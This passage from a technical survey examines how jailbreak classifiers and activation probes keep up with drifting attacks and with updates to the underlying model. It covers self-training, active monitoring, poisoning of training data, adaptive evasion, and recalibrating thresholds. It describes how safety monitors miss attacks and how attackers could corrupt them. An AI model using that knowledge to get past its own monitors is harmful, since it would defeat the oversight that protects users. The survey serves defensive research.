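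The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the classifier was least certain about. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the data, 97.8% with the most uncertain half and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. Both reduced versions did worse than the frozen classifier, which caught 98.0%.

Markov and colleagues had success with a similar selection in 2022, when they chose uncertain items for people to label. Here the classifier supplies the labels instead. Uncertain items are worth a person's time because the classifier may be wrong about them, but for the same reason its own labels for them are among the least reliable.

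Smaller classifiers had trouble too. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Classifier | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 3 billion parameters, all of them trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, about a third of the size | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| The same Llama, with only a small final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

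All three do equally well when retrained on human labels, but when they are retrained on their own labels, TinyLlama barely improves and the classifier with the small final layer gets slightly worse. That classifier's design is close to a probe, so low-compute probes may also fail to improve when retrained on their own labels.

Piet and colleagues ran each of these further tests only once. The frozen classifier's results varied enough between runs in the main experiment that a difference of a point or less could be chance. The gaps of two to five points between using a classifier's own labels and using human labels are less likely to be chance.

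### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

A jailbreak unlike anything in the training data will probably get the wrong label, and self-training then makes the mistake permanent. Piet and colleagues built a separate detector for such cases, which they call *active monitoring*. It tests whether a prompt works as a jailbreak, regardless of its wording.

1. The main model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service checks the answer. The monitor drops the prompt if the answer is harmless.
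2. GPT-4o mini separates the template from the payload and leaves an empty slot.
3. The monitor puts ten other payloads into the slot, one at a time, and sends the results to a test model, Mistral 7B. Each payload asks for a different kind of harm, and Mistral refuses all ten when asked plainly.
4. The moderation service checks the ten answers and names the kind of harm in each one.
5. The monitor counts how many different kinds of harm appear. If there are at least five, it treats the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

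Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers means that only a template that works with many payloads gets a high count. Long stories written to get one particular thing are often mistaken for such templates. The test model tends to ignore the new payload and continue the story, so all ten answers may be harmful in the same way, which gives a count of one. If a template is too weak, the model refuses and the count is near zero.

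The method needs no training and no human labels, and it did not get worse over the ten months. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, though it is not meant to find failed ones. It misses a working jailbreak if the user asks for something mild, but a template that becomes popular will soon be used again with a more harmful request, which the method can catch.

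Its mistakes come from the tools it depends on. The moderation service sometimes flagged harmless requests, including one to summarize a study about parents' awareness of child abuse, because they contained sensitive words. Mistral also answered some harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Some templates were so long that they filled Mistral's context window and left no room for an answer.

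Using a small test model creates another problem that this data could not reveal. A template that relies on an ability Mistral lacks, such as reading an unusual encoding, may work on the main model but would fail on Mistral, so the monitor would not flag it. A developer would probably need a test model about as capable as the main model, which would make each check more expensive.

### Two attacks that neither method had seen

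Piet and colleagues then tried both detectors on jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GCG, two published programs that automatically search for text that bypasses a model's safeguards. The ten months of data contained no such jailbreaks.

| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Share that drew a harmful answer | 77% | 74% |
| Of those, caught by active monitoring | 51% | 79% |
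| Of those, caught by the self-trained classifier | 10% | 14% |

The classifier that had caught 99.7% of familiar jailbreaks missed almost 90% of these. Active monitoring did much better but still missed about half of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Most of its misses happened because GPT-4o mini could not find the boundary between template and payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

These attacks may be somewhat unusual, because ordinary content filters can recognise the harmful request in automatically optimised prompts, as Xin and colleagues found. Piet and colleagues' classifier had instead learned to look for templates. Its "harmless" training examples included some prompts that had drawn toxic answers without containing a jailbreak, so it may have learned to give little weight to the request itself. A developer who also runs an ordinary content filter would be less exposed than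 the table suggests. A new technique that hides the request would be harder for all developers to detect.

### Using the two methods together

The two methods make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained classifier missed, 57% had led the model to give a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. When Piet and colleagues used active monitoring to check everything the classifier had not flagged, the combination caught 99.9% of jailbreaks with a 1.1% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% and 1% for the classifier alone.

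The gain is small because the data contain few really new jailbreaks. It also appears only at a fairly high false positive rate. Active monitoring alone flags about 1% of harmless prompts, so a system that blocked everything the monitoring flagged could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate, however good the classifier was.

Piet and colleagues therefore suggest giving the monitor's findings to analysts instead of using them directly as training labels. When an analyst confirms a new kind of jailbreak, the developer can add it to the classifier's training data or multiply it through proliferation. At a 1% false positive rate, though, a service with a million prompts a day would give analysts about 10,000 false leads to check each day. A main model that gives fewer harmful answers than Mistral would produce fewer leads, and analysts could save time by checking each template once, but they would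 still have some checking to do.

Another limitation is that the monitor finds a jailbreak only after the jailbreak has worked, because it starts from a harmful answer and then runs up to ten more queries.

### Was the drift really slow?

Piet and colleagues say self-training succeeded because universal jailbreaks changed slowly. Part of that slowness comes from how they built the data. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 templates (two of the 76 were never drawn), so each template appears about 40 times on average, with only the payload changed. Once the classifier has labelled the first few copies of a template correctly, it can easily label the rest.

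This doesn't explain the whole result. Templates that first appear at their peak arrive more suddenly than they would in real life, which makes the data a harder test in that respect. The self-trained classifier also missed only about ten of about 3,500 jailbreaks in nine months, so it can't have overlooked any widely used template for long. It recognised new templates, at least of the kinds people were writing in 2023.

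Another worry is that the jailbreaks came almost entirely from two collections and the harmless prompts from a third, so a classifier can do well partly by learning what each collection looks like. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with probes trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 with the usual method, in which test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when a whole dataset was held back for the test. Across four models, the usual method overstated AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points. A simple classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

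Fomin's datasets included many kinds of attack besides universal jailbreaks, and he didn't test weekly retraining, so his figures can't be used to correct the 99.7%. But the new data in Piet and colleagues' experiment came from the same three collections every week, so the experiment couldn't show whether the classifier was relying on the style of those collections.

The false positive rate may not carry over either. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may produce a quite different rate on another. This change is hard to detect when a classifier trains on its own labels, because detecting it requires labels from another source. So somebody still has to check a sample of harmless prompts from time to time.

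The evidence is mixed on whether real jailbreaks still change slowly. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that users' strategies stayed much the same over time while models' answers became less toxic. This is consistent with slow drift, but jailbreaks can be new without being complex, and a simple new idea can defeat a classifier as well as a complicated one. The study also warns that academic researchers may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks, and that one could spread quickly after publication.

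The data also end in 2023, before models gained many of the abilities that attackers now use. Piet and colleagues expect completely new techniques to appear over longer periods and note that multi-turn and single-purpose attacks may drift differently.

### One prompt in six was a jailbreak

Another limitation is that jailbreaks make up about 17% of the prompts in Piet and colleagues' data, while on a real service they may be rarer than one in a thousand. That difference would change the quality of the labels that the classifier gives itself.

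Suppose the classifier catches 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate and uses the same threshold for its own labels.

| | The 2023 data | A service with one jailbreak per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks as a share of all prompts | 17% | 0.1% |
| Prompts labelled as jailbreaks that really are | 99.5% | 50% |

Nearly every prompt the classifier flagged as a jailbreak in the 2023 data was one, but on the realistic service, half of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Retraining on those prompts as jailbreaks could teach the classifier to block similar ones, which would raise the false positive rate and put more harmless prompts into the next round of retraining. Piet and colleagues' experiment could hardly have shown this, because a 0.1% false positive rate on their data produces only about 20 wrong labels in ten months.

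Something similar has happened in malware detection, where researchers have studied self-training for longer. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that kept retraining on its own labels. It did well in its original test, but when other researchers tested it with realistic proportions of harmless apps and malware, its performance suddenly collapsed because it was learning from its own errors. Those researchers called this *self-poisoning*. Their improved version of DroidEvolver also declined quickly once it had only its own labels to learn from.

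More careful versions have done better. Alam and colleagues keep only the labels the detector is highly confident in, with separate cut-offs for malware and harmless software, because malware changes faster and a single cut-off would discard too much of it. They also train on artificial blends of examples, which makes the confidence scores more reliable. Their method beat rival methods on five collections of software. Li and Bertino (2025) report in *LFreeDA* that their label-free method for Windows malware matches the best methods that receive 300 true labels.

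A jailbreak classifier could also learn only from labels with very high scores. Piet and colleagues tested the reverse, keeping only the uncertain prompts, and saw accuracy fall. A strict cut-off would make the labels more accurate, but it would also exclude the borderline prompts from which a classifier learns how jailbreaks are changing. Alam and colleagues likewise assume that change is gradual, and they rely on a mathematical result that bounds the error of self-training only when it is.

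### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't try to get around it. That assumption is reasonable for people who copy templates from websites, but anyone who keeps rewording a prompt until it works is already adapting. According to Fomin, later work has generally found that attacks tailored to a particular defence succeed, as they did against twelve recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

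A successful evasion does more harm to a self-training classifier than to a frozen one. A frozen classifier that misses a jailbreak will also miss the next copy, but it gets no worse. A self-training classifier labels the missed prompt as harmless and trains on that label, so it may give the next copy an even lower score. If the template then becomes popular, each week adds more wrongly labelled copies to the training data. Active monitoring could stop this by finding the template, but only if the monitor flags the answers as harmful.

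Attackers may also send prompts purely to corrupt the training data. The poisoning attacks that Huang and colleagues demonstrated against proliferation worked even though they altered only the jailbreak examples. In self-training, users also supply the harmless examples, so an attacker could corrupt both kinds. Piet and colleagues saw no such damage, but their data contained no poisoning attempts.

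Some precautions take little effort. The fixed test set that *RADE* recommends would show whether a classifier had stopped catching known jailbreaks or started blocking ordinary questions, provided that people label the set and the developer keeps it out of the training data. It would miss new blind spots that the test prompts don't cover. A developer could also limit how many training examples come from any one account, although an attacker can open several.

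### Later attempts to learn after deployment

Several later studies also update a defence while it is in use, but none of them repeats Piet and colleagues' experiment on newer traffic. The closest is by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, who worked with an Australian toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. Their classifier is a small GPT-2 model that retrains when it receives something unfamiliar. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers f(x) and computes

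d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)],

where μ is the average for known safe prompts or known unsafe ones, whichever is closer, and Σ describes how the known prompts are spread out. In the best version, a prompt counts as unfamiliar if it lies further away than 99% of the training prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested this on ten known types of jailbreak. The classifier recognised 95.5% of these jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and typically reached its best performance on a type after two examples. When they trained one classifier on all ten types in turn, it blocked every test prompt of each type after learning it. Its accuracy on ordinary-language prompts varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points during the updates.

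These results are less informative than they look because the prompts used for updating were all jailbreaks. In real use, many unfamiliar prompts are harmless, such as a question in a rare language or a new kind of document. Based on the published figures, the detector also flagged about 3.5% of the familiar prompts. On a service with a million prompts a day, that would be about 35,000 prompts, compared with perhaps 1,000 jailbreaks. If the classifier learned to block whatever was unfamiliar, it would soon block many ordinary users. Distance can help decide which prompts to review, but it can't reliably replace labels.

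Updating during use also has limits when the new attacks are very different from the training data. In one extreme test in *Test-Time Immunization* (2025), a detector trained on instructions averaging 13 tokens faced jailbreaks averaging 3,061 tokens. It caught 18.2% of them without updating and 40% with updating during the test.

Training a classifier on a new threat may also reduce its accuracy on old ones, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) points out. Piet and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining on all past data, but the dataset then grows every week, and they doubt that this would stay affordable over several years. The 2026 paper proposes training a separate small classifier for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A router sends each prompt to the relevant classifier, so only the router needs updating. However, the router has to recognise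 the new threat, which may be just as hard if the threat is well disguised.

Since self-training is safe only while change is slow, a developer would benefit from a warning when something new arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed an alarm that looks at a run of attack prompts instead of judging each one alone. For each known attack method k, they estimate pₖ(x), roughly the share of that method's known prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt x. A small value means that x does not look like method k. They then compute

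C = minₖ [average of −log pₖ(x) over the last 10 prompts]

and raise the alarm if C stays above a threshold three times in a row. Taking the minimum means that the alarm needs every known method to be a bad match. An attacker who switches from one known method to another should therefore not set it off once the older prompts have dropped out of the calculation.

The alarm detected 46% of unfamiliar methods. A version that used the whole history detected 65%, but older prompts could still affect its decisions after the attacker changed methods. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing defence and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review, the system intercepted another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

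The alarm assumes that the incoming prompts are attacks, but on a real service attacks would be scattered among far more harmless prompts. It may therefore work better on a single suspicious account than on a company's whole traffic. Because it needs no labels while it runs, a developer could use it to decide when to stop trusting the classifier's own labels and ask people for new ones.

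## 2026: What a new model version does to classifiers that read its internals

The methods described so far mostly deal with changes in prompts, but a classifier can also fail when the developer replaces the main model. This mainly affects probes, because a text classifier still reads the same text while a probe receives different activations.

### How a probe computes a score

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the lists from one layer, averages them over the tokens and computes

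score(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the averaged list for prompt x, w holds a weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. Training picks w and b so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.

Developers use probes mainly because they take so little compute to run. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, estimate that a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs for the same job. Their findings informed Google's use of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

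A good probe still takes a lot of tuning. The simple averaging probe missed 99% of harmful requests placed inside very long inputs, because a few words hardly affect such a long average. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of these requests and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, although it was trained only on short prompts. An older design did about as well when trained on long inputs, but that training cost 22 times as much.

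They also combined probes with a language model, Gemini. The system allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks prompts that score above an upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, then used a separate set of labelled prompts to pick the best version and its threshold. All of this depends on one model's activations. Their tests varied the prompts widely but kept the model the same, so it is unclear how well the probes would work on the next version of Gemini.

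### How an update can break a probe

If an update adds d(x) to the activations for prompt x, the probe's score changes by w · d(x), where w is the probe's weight vector. Only the part of d(x) along w affects the score, so a small change in that direction can push a prompt across the threshold even though a much larger change at right angles to w would have no effect. The total amount of change in the activations is therefore a poor predictor of whether the probe still works.

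If the update raises all of the probe's scores by about the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, and the developer only has to move the threshold. If the change varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, harmful and harmless scores overlap, so no threshold can separate them. The developer then has to repair or replace the probe. Findings published in 2026 differ on how often this happens.

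### Simulated drift

In a paper published in March 2026, Sahoo and colleagues ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through small Qwen models. They scaled each comment's activations to a length of one and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the toxic comments. Its AUROC was about 0.85. When they added random noise of 0.02 per number to the activations of the test comments and left the classifier unchanged, AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance.

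The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%. Noise pushes scores up and down but does not pull them towards the middle, so many wrong scores remain extreme. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain such classifiers after every model update.

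That conclusion depends on whether updates behave like random noise. In an appendix, they warn that their simulation "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms" such as fine-tuning or a change of architecture. They also list the size of drift in production updates as unknown.

The paper also understates the size of the noise. It describes a turn of about one degree, but noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers adds up to about 0.6 of the activations' original length, which turns them by roughly 31 degrees. The paper reports that AUROC also collapsed when every comment's activations were moved by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a move should add nearly the same number to every score and leave the ranking almost intact.

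### What real updates do to the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC after twelve kinds of real updates to the models. Some updates were *quantization*, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

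| Update | Share of tests in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Share in which AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's behavior, and it seems to preserve the activations too. Results also varied widely by task. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe in only 8%. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain why the probes for it did so badly.

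Fine-tuning often damages a probe, but it rarely causes a collapse like the one in the simulation. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037. Duan ran 2,520 tests, but many of them repeat the same update at six layers and with five versions of each probe, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. A developer would also pick the layer that worked best instead of using all six.

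Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. He trained probes on four *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a reasoning version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

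The activations had changed a lot. In the reasoning models, the activations for a typical prompt pointed 16 to 38 degrees away from their direction in the base model. The noise in the simulation moved them about as far, but here the probes kept working. Real training seems to move the activations for different prompts in related ways, so the prompts' scores stay in roughly the same order.

Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse probes within these model families. But his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, at a default threshold that he had not set for any particular false positive rate. AUROC does not measure how well a probe works at the specific threshold used in deployment.

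### Why AUROC can miss the problem

Suppose the probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of harmless prompts. The developer then updates the main model but keeps the probe and the threshold.

| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
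|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 95% | 99.6% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

If the scores rise, the system blocks nine times as many harmless prompts, and if they fall, it misses one in four harmful prompts instead of one in twenty. AUROC stays the same in both cases because the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts has not changed.

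Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts. With a threshold that blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts, closer to what large services need, the same rise in scores would increase the false positive rate 18-fold, to 1.8%. With a threshold that blocks 5%, the rate would increase about fivefold.

### Sixteen public model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real models. Their November 2026 study covers 16 updates between released versions of open models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version with 3,200 labelled prompts, picked the layer that worked best, and set the threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new version. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for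 a total of 18 tests.

AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria. But the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in another. The table shows six of these tests.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base → chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
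| Gemma 2 9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B → 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first Mistral update, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is slightly higher because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) A service with a million harmless prompts a day would have about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Users would complain, so the developer would soon find out.

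The last update in the table is more dangerous because it would look like an improvement to most users. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but it also blocked far fewer harmless ones. This happened in only one of the 18 tests, so the study can't show how common it is.

A company with a product already in use normally replaces one chat model with another, so the tests that started from a base model are less relevant to it. In most of those tests, Shire and Kim also gave the base and chat models the same plain text, without the formatting that chat models expect, which may have exaggerated the shift. Four of the updates replaced one released chat model with a newer one. One of these more than doubled the false positive rate, one cut it to about a twentieth, and two changed it little. Some of these four updates also changed the models' settings or the standard text around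 each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

The direction of the shift can depend on how the probe reads the activations. The Llama chat update doubled the false positive rate when Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message, but cut it by more than half when they read them at the end of the prompt. They also chose the layer again for the end-of-prompt test, which may have contributed to the difference. A developer is therefore unlikely to know the direction of the shift without measuring it.

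Even light fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on data meant to make it safer, and at the worst layer the false positive rate reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions brought it to only 1.6 times the target. The safety data seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. This was one training run on one model, but if the pattern is general, a developer that fine-tunes its main model to refuse a new jailbreak may also raise its probe's false positive rate.

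These models are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the probes are simpler than Google's. Before the updates, the probes caught only about 40% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 70% to 83% on the other. When scores fall, detection may drop less for probes that separate harmful and harmless prompts more clearly, but the false positive rate depends only on how the scores of harmless prompts move relative to the threshold.

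### Checking a probe after an update

A developer can check the false positive rate without new labels. It stores the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model and counts how many the probe now flags. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the probe should flag only about ten, so the count is noisy.

Shire and Kim therefore also estimated the rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the stored prompts' new scores, assuming a bell curve:

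estimated false positive rate = 1 − Φ((τ − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The standard deviation matters because an update can spread scores out as well as shift them. In the example above, if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.3, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.7%.

They tested the estimate at many layers of the models in their first group of updates, and raised an alarm when the estimated rate had at least doubled or halved. This caught 92% of the cases in which the real rate had changed that much, with false alarms in about 10% of the others. Counting flagged prompts worked about as well, while Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of the cases with a real change of that size.

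The developer can also use the stored prompts to notice when detection falls because all the scores have dropped, since fewer harmless prompts then cross the threshold. These prompts would not reveal an update that lowered only the scores of harmful prompts. To detect that drop, the developer also has to keep some labelled harmful prompts and run them through the new model.

Duan suggests saving effort by predicting which probes an update will damage. His predictor uses information available before anyone tests the updated model. When a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the damaged ones than a simpler method did. This could help a company with hundreds of probes, but a company with only a few can recheck them all in a single run of the stored prompts.

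### Resetting the threshold

There are three main ways to repair a probe, and none requires people to label new prompts if the policy has not changed.

| Repair | What the developer needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored prompts already known to be harmless | The false positive rate |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Most of the lost ranking, but not reliably the false positive rate |
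| Refit the probe | Stored harmful and harmless prompts with their labels | Nearly all of the lost ranking, but the probe then needs a new threshold |

Resetting the threshold takes the least work. The developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the new model and picks the threshold that blocks the intended share of them. In the example above, the developer would move the threshold to 3.33 if every score had risen by 1, or to 1.33 if every score had fallen by 1. In both cases the probe would again block 1% of harmless prompts and catch 95% of harmful ones.

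In nine tests on their first group of updates, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in this way. Detection usually ended up close to its old level or higher. After the Mistral update with the 15% false positive rate, however, the probe had caught 79% of harmful prompts only because it was blocking so much. With the new threshold it caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. The update had therefore slightly worsened the probe's ranking of prompts, not enough to change AUROC much but enough to reduce detection at a strict threshold.

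The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts that users send now. The developer also has to protect them from tampering, because anyone who can change them can influence the new threshold. Some developers also need stored attacks. For example, Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks, so repeating their procedure requires labelled examples of both harmless prompts and attacks.

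Choosing a threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before avoids the need for stored prompts, but it works only while the share of attacks stays the same. Shire and Kim simulated an increase in harmful prompts from 1% to 5% of traffic at the time of the update. The probe then caught only 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts, because more prompts scored high and the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant.

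A new threshold can't fix a probe whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts have come to overlap. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a frozen probe on Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning attacks that used a few examples. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 depending on the layer and attack. A classifier that looked only at the words in the prompt scored 0.813, so in the worst case the probe ranked prompts barely better than the word-based classifier did.

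### Realigning the activations

Realignment translates the new model's activations back into the form that the old probe expects. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and looks for a matrix A that makes

Σ ‖A · h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over those prompts. The probe then reads A · h_new(x) instead of h_new(x). Nobody has to know which prompts are harmful, but the developer needs the old model or a stored copy of its activations. The translation need not slow the system down. For a linear probe, the developer can combine A with the weights w once and use the result as a new set of weights.

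Duan tried realignment in 216 tests. In 111 of them, the update had damaged the probe enough to need repair, and realignment repaired every one. For the probes that detect personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning had moved the information the probes used rather than erasing it.

His definition of a repair was fairly generous, though. He counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70, and the definition did not take the threshold into account. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold after realigning and measured the false positive rate in 27 cases, nine of which used models they had fine-tuned themselves. The rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general matrix, and in 13 with a matrix limited to rotations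 and reflections. So a developer that realigns the activations should still check the threshold and will often have to reset it.

### Refitting the probe

Refitting means training a new probe on the old labelled prompts, which takes one pass through the new model for each prompt and a short training run. Duan found that refitting recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that frozen probes had lost. In Shire and Kim's tests, the frozen probes had lost so little that refitting changed AUROC by a median of 0.002.

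After a major update, refitting the probe is probably the safest choice for a company that still has its old labels. The refitted probe will also need a new threshold. Resetting the threshold alone makes more sense after small, frequent updates, or when an outside auditor has harmless prompts but no labelled attacks. Refitting takes longer for a production probe such as Google's, because developers also have to repeat the search for a good starting point and retest the probe on long inputs and conversations.

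Sahoo and colleagues also worry that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes harmful text harder for any probe to recognise. By one measure, toxic and harmless comments were 19% less distinct in their chat model than in their base model. But the chat model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the difference may have had other causes. Two later studies suggest the opposite. In Shire and Kim's tests, probes refitted after a base model became a chat model ranked prompts slightly better than the old probes did. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements in OLMo-3, an open model. The probes' error was lower after assistant training than before, whatever the number of labels.

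A probe refitted to the new model still learns only from the kinds of prompts in the stored collection, so the developer has to add examples of any technique that the model's new abilities make possible.

### Probes that can move between models

A developer could also design a probe that doesn't depend on one model's activations in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference prompts, which they call anchors. For each anchor they compute the angle

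s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ),

where u contains the model's activations for the new prompt, from all layers, and v those for the anchor. With 600 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. The probe learns from these angles. To move it to a new model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once, without labels.

The idea relies on different models representing the same prompts as similar, and they largely do. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a separate safety classifier would label an exchange as unsafe. On one dataset, the probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on a different model. On another dataset, the AUROCs were 0.875 and 0.836. Most of these transfers were between models from different companies, which is harder than moving to the next version of the same model. The anchored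 probes also held up better than ordinary ones after updates to a single model.

Transferred probes still perform much worse than refitted ones, and Bakker and Louizos found cases where the transfer failed although a probe trained on the new model would have worked. Besides AUROC, they report detection at a false positive rate of 10%, about a hundred times what a large service could accept. Refitting is the better choice for a developer that has labelled prompts, while anchors are more useful to someone who has access to a new model but not to the labelled data behind the original probe.

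## 2023 to 2026: Keeping a library of attack templates current

A developer can keep a library of jailbreak templates and rerun them to test the new version whenever it replaces its main model or retrains a classifier. It can also train classifiers on the templates themselves or on variants generated from them through proliferation.

These two uses conflict because a classifier will usually catch a template it has trained on, so a test with that template is a poor measure of how the classifier handles new attacks. Splitting the library at random doesn't help much, because near-copies of the same template end up in both the training and test sets. It is safer to hold back whole techniques for testing, or to split by date, as Anthropic did with its red-teaming prompts.

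### From scraped lists to organised collections

The first libraries were lists of whatever people had posted, such as the prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023. These lists tend to have many role-play templates and few examples of less well-known techniques. A forum post may also leave out which model version a template worked on.

JailbreakBench and WildTeaming, both from 2024, were more systematic. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes JailbreakBench as a benchmark built on attacks that other people can run, with fixed test settings, so that researchers can track attacks and defences over time. WildTeaming extracted techniques from real chatbot conversations and combined them into new prompts.

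*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) compared several collections of prompts on ten models. Plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, succeeded 18.4% of the time on average. Putting the same requests into templates from Shen and colleagues' collection raised this only to 27.4%. WildTeaming's prompts, which contain their own harmful requests, succeeded 63.2% of the time.

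In March 2023, the widely shared templates in Shen and colleagues' collection got answers from GPT-3.5 68.5% of the time. The two studies used different models, requests and grading, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the templates have weakened. But an old template that raises a plain request's success rate by only nine points is a weak test.

### Choosing attacks from a taxonomy

The mix of techniques in a library affects the measured attack success rate as much as the quality of the templates does. Suppose 10% of role-play attacks and 50% of encoded attacks succeed against a model. A library of 90% role-play and 10% encoded attacks will give a success rate of 14%, while an evenly split library will give 30% for the same model.

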